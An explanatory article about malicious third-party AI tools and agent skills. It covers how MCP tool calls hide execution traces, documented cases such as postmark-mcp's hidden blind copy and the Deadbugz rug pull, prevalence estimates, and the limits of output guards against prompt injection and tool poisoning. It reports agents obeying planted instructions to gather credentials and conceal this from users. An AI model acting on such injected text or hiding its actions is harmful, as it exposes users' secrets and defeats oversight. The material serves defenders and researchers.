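# Malicious third-party AI tools, and how to score their trustworthiness

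## What a third-party AI tool is, and what its user can see of it

A third-party AI tool is a function that an AI agent can call, written and often run by someone other than the agent's developer or user. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. It uses tools to act on anything beyond its own text, for example to query a database, edit a file or send an email. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* reports that more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, existed by that December. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the standard's current version, put downloads of the main MCP software kits at close to half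 a billion a month.

A third-party AI tool can do what it promises and, in the same run, copy data, change files or misuse the credentials it holds. A trust score estimates how likely a given version of a tool is to behave as declared, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate. The evidence for the estimate depends on what people outside the tool can observe, which is less than most users would guess.

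### One call to an email tool

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence for agents, divides a call to a tool such as send_email into four parts: a definition d, an input x, an output y and an execution trace τ.

The call begins when the application requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a definition d: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. For send_email, the description might be "sends a message", and the schema might require a recipient, a subject and a body. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, stress that the model can read d while it plans but cannot inspect the tool's code. If the user has asked the agent to send a price quote to a customer, the model picks send_email based on d and fills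 in the three fields with the values that make up the input x.

The application sends x to the server, and the tool runs. Whatever it does while running makes up the execution trace τ: its network connections, its file changes, its calls to other services. In an honest email tool τ contains a connection to a mail service and one message to one recipient. The server then returns the output y, perhaps the words "Message sent" and an identifier. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues:

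⟨d, x⟩ → (y, τ)

| Part | In the email call | Who produces it | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | "Sends an email"; needs recipient, subject, body | The server | Yes, before the call |
| x | The customer's address and the text of the quote | The agent | Yes |
| τ | The connections and messages the tool actually made | The tool, as it runs | No |
| y | "Message sent", with an identifier | The server | Yes, after the call |

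MCP returns the tool's output y to the agent but does not return the trace τ. The trace stays where the tool ran unless someone has set up auditing there, which Zhou and colleagues note is typically feasible when users host the server themselves. Suppose the tool secretly adds a second recipient to every message, as in the postmark-mcp case described in the next section. Only τ changes. The tool's definition and the agent's input stay the same, and the tool still truthfully returns "Message sent".

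The server wrote two of the three parts that the agent sees. The third, x, records what the agent asked for but doesn't show what the tool did with the request. The user may see less than the agent, because the specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show a tool's inputs before sending them.

The July 2026 revision adds a convention for passing trace identifiers between client and server, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The identifiers follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and let a cooperative operator match its own logs to an agent's calls. The server's operator still produces these logs, and one who hides a recipient from the user can also leave it out of the logs.

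### Servers, skills, registries and marketplaces

The Agentic AI Foundation describes three participants in MCP. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host contains a client for each server, which exchanges messages with that server. The server provides one or more tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the set of tools may change over time and may depend on the credentials sent with the request, so two users with different permissions can receive different lists from the same server. Server names are not guaranteed to be unique, and the specification advises clients not to use them to tell servers apart.

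A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. It fits the four letters poorly. An MCP call sends out an x and returns a y, and a defender can log both. A skill's text goes into the model's working context and influences what the model does next, so its effects appear as the agent's own actions through other tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* covers a white paper by the security vendor Noma, whose researchers point out that a defender can see a skill load but can only guess which later action came from which instruction. They see one advantage in skills, which is that they are usually static files that someone must update by hand, while a server configured to use the latest version fetches new code whenever the agent loads it.

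Users find servers through registries and marketplaces. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened an official MCP Registry in preview in September 2025. Each entry contains metadata rather than code. It gives the server's name and either a package on a public repository, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or the web address of a server that the publisher runs. The registry accepts both open-source and closed-source servers. According to its documentation, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain that matches the server's name. It leaves security scanning to the package repositories and to the marketplaces that use its data, which can also add ratings or curation. Maintainers can remove spam and malicious entries by hand.

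A listing is therefore good evidence of who controls a name, but almost no evidence of what the code does. According to the Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ, publishers cannot change a version's metadata once it is published. But if the entry points to a web address, the program at that address can still change.

### On the user's machine, or on the publisher's

A local server runs on the user's own computer. According to the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent, a local server has the same privileges as the client that started it, so users should approve the exact start command and confine the server to a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. Without a sandbox, an email tool can read documents and saved credentials that have nothing to do with email. Installation is also risky. In a proposal on client security,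 MCP contributors warned that one-click installers can run commands the user never sees.

The user can read a local server's code and record its trace. People usually also assume that local code doesn't change on its own. Schneider writes in *Why MCP security is different* that a remote operator can switch a tool's description at will or on a timer, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update.

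Measurements by James Lagermann of the security company Corelight weaken that contrast. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that an administrator had configured to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, with no change to the configuration, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, which are the packages by other people that it relied on. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library. The launcher kept the server's own version fixed, but each time it rebuilt the environment it downloaded the dependencies again from PyPI. It ignored the project's lock file, which fixes every dependency by its cryptographic hash. In one week, the servers on the same workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a hijacked dependency would have had the same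 access.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation of 23 would pull dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The 35 came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so the proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general. Corelight tested a remedy in a small trial by freezing five servers, installing each once from a hash-pinned lock file with update checks off. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages always matched the list from the first day. However, frozen packages become outdated. In one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security.

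When a publisher runs the server, the user cannot see its code, keep it at a fixed version, or audit the machines it runs on. The operator can replace the code between two calls. However, the server has no direct access to the user's files. It works with what the agent sends and any account access the user has granted, and those accounts sometimes keep a partial record of what it does. If send_email works through the user's own mailbox, for example, the mailbox's logs may show a hidden recipient. Many real tools combine the two arrangements, with a small local program that forwards requests to the publisher's service. Reading the local program's code shows what leaves the user's machine, but not what happens to it afterwards.

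### What the MCP specification offers, and how far a client may rely on it

The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) updated its roadmap on 16 November, moving the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Three features of the current version are relevant to trust.

A tool's definition may include an output schema, which specifies the form of its results. If it does, the server must return results that conform, and the client should check them. Few servers seem to use one. olaservo, in *Structured Content vs Content*, read the code of 22 popular servers and found that 18 returned only plain content, with no structured output that a client could check against a schema. A developer reported on Apple's forum, in *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, that the server in Apple's programming environment declared an output schema but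 returned no structured content. Passing the check shows only that a result has the right form, so an email tool that secretly adds a recipient would still pass.

Annotations are four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches out to an open set of external parties. A tool without hints is treated as the worst case on all four. A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The rule does not really answer him, because it makes the hints useful only to someone who has already decided whether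 to trust the server, which is the question a trust score is meant to settle. In practice, most clients treat every installed server as trusted.

The hints are also too coarse to distinguish an honest email tool from the one with the hidden recipient. The publisher of either tool could truthfully mark it as not read-only and as contacting the outside world.

The third feature is a notice that the list of tools has changed. A server that supports these notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed to them. The notice does not describe the change, so the client must fetch the list again and compare it with the old one, which the section on schema stability covers. Since July, the server also states how long clients may treat each list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Notices from an honest server save its clients some work, but a publisher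 who wants to hide a change can choose not to send one. No notice is required if the code behind a tool changes but its definition does not.

Following any of these rules is voluntary. Before the July revision, the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification said that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, and described tools as arbitrary code execution. A client can use schemas, hints and notices to catch mistakes and see what a publisher has declared, but it has no basis for relying on them for protection against a publisher who lies.

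### Reliable, secure, honest

People who ask whether they can trust a tool may want to know whether it is reliable, secure or honest. An unreliable tool does its job badly, for example by losing one email in ten. An insecure tool has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over, even if it works well and its publisher means well. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that Google and the security company Rapid7 are among the organisations that have acknowledged MCP-related flaws. A dishonest tool does things that its publisher conceals, which is the most important concern with malicious tools.

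A tool can be reliable and secure but dishonest. Someone who wants to keep collecting other people's email has good reason to build an email tool that never fails, because users keep tools that work. Its uptime, valid outputs and good reviews will all make it look trustworthy. Averaging scores for reliability, security and honesty can therefore rank a dishonest tool above an honest one. With invented scores from 0 to 1, a dishonest tool that gets 0.99 for reliability, 0.95 for security and 0.20 for honesty averages 0.71, while an honest tool that gets 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90 averages 0.70. The three problems also need different remedies. An unreliable tool needs a retry or a replacement and a vulnerable one needs a patch, but after a dishonest one the user has to withdraw its access and change the credentials it held.

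Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent, or about 1,900 tools. They counted a mismatch when a tool's function differed from the one it claimed, or when running it had effects it didn't disclose. Most mismatches were in function, especially tools that claimed to do more than they could, and a small fraction of servers accounted for most of the mismatched tools. Many of these mismatches may come from outdated documentation, which makes a tool unreliable but doesn't mean its publisher is dishonest.

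Undisclosed effects are harder to interpret. One of their examples is a weather tool that also stores the queried city, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service, none of which its description mentions. The developer may have meant only to improve recommendations, but code written to steal data could look much the same except for the address it sends the data to. A scorer can record the undeclared upload as soon as it is discovered, but needs further evidence to call it theft, such as what data was sent, where it went, and whether the publisher tried to hide it.

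## What malicious tools do, and the cases on record

Hu, Jia and colleagues point out in *MalTool* (2026) that a local tool usually does not see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them on as inputs. But without a sandbox, the tool inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory, its reference documents, and the user's passwords and keys. A malicious tool gains this access because a user installed it and an agent chose it for a task, whereas ordinary malware often has to exploit a flaw in the system.

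### Thirteen harmful behaviours

Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours and group them by the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and code stay as their owner left them) and availability (the system keeps working). The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's prompts and the agent's history to a remote address; saving them locally for later collection; sending local files to a remote address; searching for credentials; misusing credentials | A note-taking tool uploads the file in which the user keeps cloud passwords |
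| Integrity | Planting records in the agent's memory or reference documents; deleting local files; deleting database records; downloading a malicious program | A calendar tool writes into the agent's memory that a stranger's bank account belongs to a regular supplier |
| Availability | Taking over the processor; taking over the graphics processor; slowing down responses; encrypting files | An image-resizing tool mines cryptocurrency on the user's graphics card |

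The email tool with the hidden recipient belongs in the first row because it passes on text that the agent gave it as input. Hu and colleagues do not claim their list is complete.

Attackers seem to favour a small part of what malicious tools can do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills in two public registries, 107 of which went after credentials. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by their main goal. The two most common goals were stealing credentials and installing malware, the latter accounting for 34 skills. Other skills switched off safety controls, intercepted every message the user wrote, or enrolled the agent with a server from which the attacker could send it commands. Liu and colleagues had no category for hijacked processors or slow responses, so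 their count does not show how often those occur.

The 13 behaviours describe what a tool's code does, but a tool can also do harm through its text, by persuading the agent to act for the attacker. Liu and colleagues identified 632 malicious elements in their 157 skills and found 84.2 per cent of them in the file of written instructions and 8.5 per cent in executable code. They also found two strategies, which only eight skills combined. In 110 skills, the attacker had the agent download and run outside code, often to collect credentials. In 16 others, the attacker tried to override the agent's instructions or safety rules without any such download.

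Writing malicious tools takes little skill or money. Hu and colleagues used AI coding models, including models trained to refuse harmful requests, to write them at an average cost of one to three cents per working tool.

### When the harm begins

A check made when a user installs a tool can only catch what is there at the time. Many tools are malicious from their first version, so an inspector has something to find but no clean version to compare it with. The malicious material may also be outside the package. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes V.A.P.E., a server for cryptocurrency security listed in the official MCP Registry. Its entry linked to a clean package and to a code repository that contained malicious material. OX, a security vendor, attributes that material to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, and says it had not seen the worm delivered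 through that registry before.

A rug pull is a tool that behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one in April 2025. Its test server first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description so that the agent would send the user's chat history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool.

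Tools can also turn malicious without their publisher's knowledge. On the workstation that Corelight studied, the assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and the launcher had stored 19 different builds of the same release, roughly one every two days. Help Net Security explains that a hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, so a server that rebuilds itself this often has more chances to pick one up. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Help Net Security also reports that an attacker hijacked Amazon's Q coding extension through a pull request (a proposed code change) containing instructions for the extension to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

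Control of a remote server can also pass to someone else. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX found expired domains among 15,465 public MCP servers. Anyone who buys an expired domain can answer requests that agents still send to it.

Some tools turn harmful through remote content, even though the tool itself hasn't changed since reviewers approved it. The tool tells the agent to read a web page and follow its instructions, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it at any time. Agents often comply. Bruce Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes research that traced such installations to coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, said that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth, and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

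Comparing a tool's versions can expose many rug pulls. It won't reveal the attack if the tool was malicious from the start, or if the harmful instructions are on someone else's web page.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark is a service that delivers email for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published an MCP server on GitHub but not yet on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free there. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, a software engineer in Paris copied the code and published it on npm under that name. His first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every email to an address of his own.

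Neither the email's other recipients nor the agent could see the blind copy. Koi found no other change in the new version. The tool's apparent purpose and its publisher's reputation stayed the same. He used what Koi took to be his real name, and his GitHub profile was full of legitimate projects.

When Koi contacted him, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail, as SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* notes. Koi advised users to remove the package and change any passwords or keys that had been sent by email. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, and its own service was unaffected.

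The published dates don't show how long the tool was clean before the malicious update. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates that update to 17 September, but Koi's report lists the versions without dates. Koi warns that tools in general can be legitimate for months before turning malicious, but doesn't establish how long this one was. A publisher can release 15 versions over a year or in a few days, so the number of clean versions is a poor measure of how long a tool has been clean.

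Sources also give different download figures. Koi reports 1,500 a week, while another figure in circulation is 1,643 in total. Both can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week, in which case the package never had the steady weekly audience that Koi's wording suggests.

Koi estimated the damage by assuming that 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. If each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the publisher would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Koi presents this estimate as a guess, and the number of victims is much less well established than the hidden line of code.

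Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Koi later documented another, according to Fogel. That package began as a working command tool, and a later update added two backdoors, one that ran at installation and one that ran during use.

### The ClawHub skills, early 2026

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20 per cent of the registry.

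*MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that 607 of them (86.3 per cent) described an ordinary task but told the user or agent to install something else first. This supposed prerequisite caused the harm. The trick works on the first day, so the attacker doesn't need to build up trust beforehand. Older attacks on software packages used it too, and *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its sample is the same kind of abuse in a new setting. The 703 skills came largely from a few big campaigns, so they are a weak guide to what other attackers might try.

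Some attackers targeted money directly. The security vendor Straiker describes ClawHub skills that drained Solana, a cryptocurrency, from wallets. The skills stored wallet keys as readable text and routed payments through services the attackers controlled. Agents promoted these skills to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Straiker classed about 5 per cent of the skills it analysed as malicious or dangerous, including some in a grey area. Snyk, another vendor, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82 per cent of those it scanned, which implies a total of about 4,000. It also confirmed 76 malicious payloads by human review. If each payload was in a different skill, about 2 per cent of the skills were malicious.

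Cisco's figures also imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, so registry size cannot explain why one estimate is 2 per cent and another 20. The vendors may have looked at different times or counted different things. The 703 samples in *MalSkillBench* suggest that Snyk's 76 was well below the total number of malicious skills that attackers placed on ClawHub over time. Snyk's much larger figure of 36.82 per cent includes non-malicious skills with mistakes such as a key left in the code.

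### AIR's test skill, June 2026

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR published an experiment with a harmless skill that offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill's file contained no malicious code. It sent the agent for instructions to a documentation page at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the page. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the new version collected only the user's email address.

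AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, after a promotion that included an Instagram advertisement. AIR is the only source for that number, and it sells security products. Other parts of the story have independent support. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the pull request, the review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available in September.

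In Hoppe's reading of the file, only the address was wrong, and a reviewer had to know Google's real one to notice. An honest author would also send the agent to the current documentation and let it handle the installation, because a new software kit changes often.

The experiment also shows a limit to the advantage that Noma's researchers saw in static skill files. AIR's file never changed during the experiment, but the instructions that mattered were on the web page.

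### Deadbugz and skills.sh, August 2026

On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated software projects within about 75 minutes. Fogel, whose company Pillar Security named the campaign Deadbugz, found that 17 of the requests would have connected the project to a remote MCP server called productivity-suite. The server offered one tool to format text and another to summarise it.

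Both worked normally at first. The server counted each client's calls and, after three, began returning different tool descriptions. The new descriptions told the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user. Using only harmless text, Pillar saw the change on the live server and matched it to the server's public source code.

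The attacker had built Deadbugz's malicious text into the server and held it back, so the attack would look like a rug pull to a user, but someone reading the source code could have found the text before the first call. A test that stopped too early would have shown two tools that seemed harmless. There is good evidence of how the attack worked, but little sign that it did any damage. When Pillar reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed and four were open, and no project had merged any of them through GitHub's usual process.

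The other August case was on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned existing skills and published them under similar names. The clones were harmless at first. After they had gathered many installs, the attackers added instructions to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and send them out. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, which contain nothing for a scanner to inspect, and believes attackers were holding the names for later use.

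One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity says this figure counts installs, not people, and that it cannot tell how many people fell victim. The figure also combines installs from before and after the skills turned malicious. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but, as with postmark-mcp, users still have to delete the copies on their machines.

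### How common malice is

Estimates of the share of tools that are malicious range from well under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, largely because researchers count different things. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (June 2025) reported that its AI code analysis had flagged nearly 8 per cent of MCP servers on GitHub as potentially malicious. VirusTotal called the audit preliminary and warned that careless code can have serious flaws without any bad intent. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but does not establish that a server is malicious.

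A tool can be risky without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, in which researchers observed that a skill with harmless content can still be dangerous if it has too much authority. One example is a non-malicious tool that can delete any file on a computer. Studies that count dangerous abilities will therefore report much higher numbers than studies that look for malicious intent.

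Liu and colleagues used a stricter test than most. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to narrow these to 4,287 suspicious candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials and watched for warning signs, such as the credentials leaving the machine. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 candidates. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

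The true share of malicious skills is probably higher than 0.16 per cent. Each test ran for at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. They re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that eight, or about 1.9 per cent, were attacks the test had missed. If the same rate applies to all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, about 80 more were malicious, which would raise the share to about 0.24 per cent. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Nobody has shown how many of those would have done harm, so the uncertainty is larger than the difference between 0.16 and 0.24 per cent.

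One actor produced 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1 per cent), using a template and impersonating known brands. Without that actor, the confirmed malicious share of the collection would fall to about 0.07 per cent. If a single campaign can change the result this much among nearly 100,000 skills, it can easily dominate a registry of 4,000, as on ClawHub. Liu and colleagues' percentage should not be applied to MCP servers, which they did not study.

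Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October for its November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The magazine does not state how many OX judged malicious, so its account gives no overall rate, and the percentages it does give describe different populations.

| Finding | Which components it describes |
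|---|---|
| 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning; 16% ran code on installation or import | MCP servers that OX had flagged |
| 26% and 0% for the same two findings; 44% told the agent to send data out | Agent skills, apparently those that OX had flagged |
| OX found a source owner for 70% | MCP servers; the figure for npm packages was 93% |
| 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled | Apparently MCP servers; the article does not specify whether all or only flagged ones |
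| 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed | Necessarily components judged malicious; the article does not specify whether only MCP servers or all four groups |

Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to control a model's behaviour, and tool poisoning hides such text in a tool's definition. Both were more common among the flagged MCP servers than code that runs on installation. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most of the malicious material in skills is in the instructions.

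The 82 per cent is a share of the components OX had already judged malicious, not of all MCP servers. It counts those that were malicious in the first version OX observed, which may not be the first version published. If a tool was clean in May and turned malicious in June, and OX first saw it in July, OX would count it in the 82 per cent. The share that was malicious from the start may therefore be lower than 82 per cent, and the share of rug pulls higher than the remaining 18 per cent.

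OX's percentages also count components rather than victims, so they cannot show how much of the harm comes from rug pulls. Rug pulls may account for a larger share of the harm than of the tools, because an attacker who waits can gain users before making a tool malicious, as happened with the skills.sh clones.

OX found no source owner for 30 per cent of the MCP servers, so an investigator has no known publisher whose other tools they could check.

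## Why checking a tool's output is not enough

An output guard is a filter that inspects what a tool returns before the agent uses it. It is easy to add because the returned output y passes through the user's own software on its way to the model. But no output guard would have stopped postmark-mcp from blind-copying the first email to its publisher, because the guard would have run only after the email was sent, and the output would have shown no sign of the copy.

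### The side effect comes first

A guard that checks a tool's output can act only after the tool has run and the server has returned the output, y. If the tool is a malicious send_email, the message may already have reached both the customer and the attacker. Blocking y stops the agent from reading "Message sent", but it doesn't recall either email. It can also add to the harm, because an agent that gets no confirmation may try again and send the attacker a second copy.

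The harm from a late alarm depends on whether anyone can undo what the tool did. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup or replace a stolen password, although the thief may have used the password by then. Nobody can take back a document that a stranger has copied. A late alarm still helps if it prevents the next call, since a tool that copies every email, for example, does most of its damage through repetition. But the guard can raise that alarm only if something in y indicates that the tool is malicious.

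### When an honest and a malicious tool return the same words

Bayes' rule states how much an output should change a user's opinion of a tool. For a given definition d and input x:

P(malicious | y) / P(honest | y) = [P(y | malicious) / P(y | honest)] × [P(malicious) / P(honest)]

The last factor is the odds, before the call, that the tool is malicious. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how often malicious tools return this output divided by how often honest tools do.

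Suppose, with invented numbers, that one email tool in 100 secretly adds a recipient, so the odds that a tool is malicious are 1 to 99. Suppose also that honest and malicious tools both return "Message sent" on 98 per cent of calls. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so a successful call leaves the odds unchanged. A thousand successful calls would show the user that the tool is reliable, but the odds that it is malicious would still be 1 to 99.

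No choice of model or rule can improve on this, because a guard of this kind decides whether to pass or flag from y alone. If honest and malicious tools return the same outputs equally often, the guard must flag both equally often, so one that catches 90 per cent of the malicious tools also flags 90 per cent of the honest ones. More generally, a guard's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of outputs. That distance is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the probability that an honest tool's output falls in the set and the probability that a malicious tool's output does.

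In practice the ratio may differ slightly from 1. An extra connection can slow the reply, or a careless attacker may word an error message oddly. If a feature is 5 per cent more common in replies from malicious tools, the ratio is 1.05, and the odds that the tool is malicious rise from 1:99 to about 1:94. A guard could combine many such clues over time, but the attacker controls the output and can remove any clue that becomes known.

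The trace can be far more informative. Suppose a log of outgoing mail shows an unrequested recipient on 95 per cent of calls to malicious tools and 0.1 per cent of calls to honest ones, where it might be a legitimate archive copy. The likelihood ratio is 950, so one such entry raises the probability that the tool is malicious from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Attackers don't need much skill to keep a tool's output normal. Hu and colleagues inserted harmful functions into 5,727 real tools, using a method meant to leave each tool working as advertised. For the behaviours that copy data, the added code used the inputs the tool already received, so the tool's interface did not change. To confirm that a generated function did harm, they ran it in a controlled environment and looked for effects such as network traffic, changed files or heavy processor use. None of the 13 tests they describe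 relies on the text the tool returned.

### Which harms leave a mark

The table covers the 13 behaviours from the previous section, with similar ones merged, and adds two harms a tool can cause through the content it returns.

| Harm | Mark in the output | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions aimed at the agent | Yes, when the tool returns them | The tool's description, which can also contain them |
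| False data | Yes, but only a check against the right answer reveals it | An independent source |
| Slow responses | Yes, in the time of arrival | Response times of similar tools |
| Copying prompts, inputs or files | None | Network connections, new local files |
| Searching for credentials | None | Records of which files the tool read |
| Misusing credentials | None at first; later calls may fail when a quota runs out | Logs and bills of the accounts concerned |
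| Planting records in the agent's memory | None at first; the agent later makes odd choices | Changes to the memory files |
| Deleting or encrypting data | None until someone needs the data | File and database changes |
| Downloading a malicious program | None until the program runs | Network connections, new files |
| Taking over a processor | Perhaps a slower reply | Processor use |

The false-data row is the least clear-cut. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to list the doors that an employee called Emma could open. A malicious tool was supposed to return Emma's passkey but returned John's. The agent put that passkey into a correct database query, which ran without error and returned a list of John's doors. The false value was visible in y and had the right format. A guard could have caught it only by looking up Emma's passkey somewhere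 else, which would have made the tool largely unnecessary.

When a tool does something malicious and the harm shows only later, every output from then until the discovery looks clean. A scorer who counts clean outputs as good behaviour will therefore raise the tool's score while the harm is still hidden.

### What output guards do well

Injected instructions are the best case for an output guard, because neither the timing argument nor the likelihood argument applies to them. The hostile text is in the tool's output, y, where a filter can find it, and it does no harm until the agent acts on it.

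Malicious text often comes from a stranger and reaches the agent through a legitimate tool. A tool that reads email, for example, returns whatever people have written to the user. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), 92.3 per cent of the MCP tools examined did nothing to clean outside data before passing it to the model. Their developers seem to have treated any valid reply from an outside service as safe, and many of the test attacks needed only fixed text in a place that an attacker could edit. The paper's first remedy is for tools to return less data, with no free text when a task needs only a count or an identifier.

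Malicious servers can also put instructions into their responses. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a remote test server that first won trust with harmless functions and could then insert such instructions. Users cannot inspect how a remote server chooses its responses, so filtering those responses is one of the few checks available. The filter has to run on every call, because early responses may be harmless.

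*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for such a filter. The filter, called the Sanitizer, is a language model that reads the user's task and a tool's output, then rewrites the output to remove any suspected injection. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time without a defence and never with the Sanitizer.

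The Sanitizer lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed from 83 to 74 per cent when nobody was attacking, but raised it from 50 to 69 per cent under attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks on which performance dropped most consistently, and blamed the Sanitizer for two of the drops and the agent's own mistakes for the other seven.

They also warn that the standard attacks are weak. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they tried stronger attacks, first disguising instructions as ordinary metadata and then using a language model that knew about the defence and revised its attack up to ten times. Together, these attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5 per cent of the time against PromptArmor, a rival filter.

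On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 68.8 to 16.3 per cent. Several of the benchmark's attack tools did harmless things or returned harmless-looking text, but the benchmark counted any call to them as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reasonably call this a flaw in the benchmark, which also forced those tools on the agent. However, a call to a real malicious tool could itself do the damage, and the same harmless-looking text would pass the filter. They state that their defence assumes secure tools that at worst pass on poisoned data, so it does not cover a tool whose publisher has hidden a recipient in it.

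Output guards can also reject malformed results before they break the next step, and remove passwords or personal details that a tool has returned by mistake. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so hostile text can travel along a chain of agents. A guard at each link can stop the attack from spreading, even if it cannot undo what the first tool did.

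### The same instruction in a description and in an output

In tool poisoning, the hostile text is in a tool's description instead of its output. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) measured how often models obey malicious text in each place. It tested ten open-weight models, five of them general-purpose and five "agent-native", meaning that their developers advertise tool use as a main aim of training.

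The test had 98 cases. In 50, the malicious instruction was in a tool's description, and in 24 it was in a tool's output. In the other 24, one tool's description was written to change how the agent used a second tool. For every case, Syed and Yasaei also put the same text in the user's message, with the same tools available. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. When they removed the malicious text, no model made such a call.

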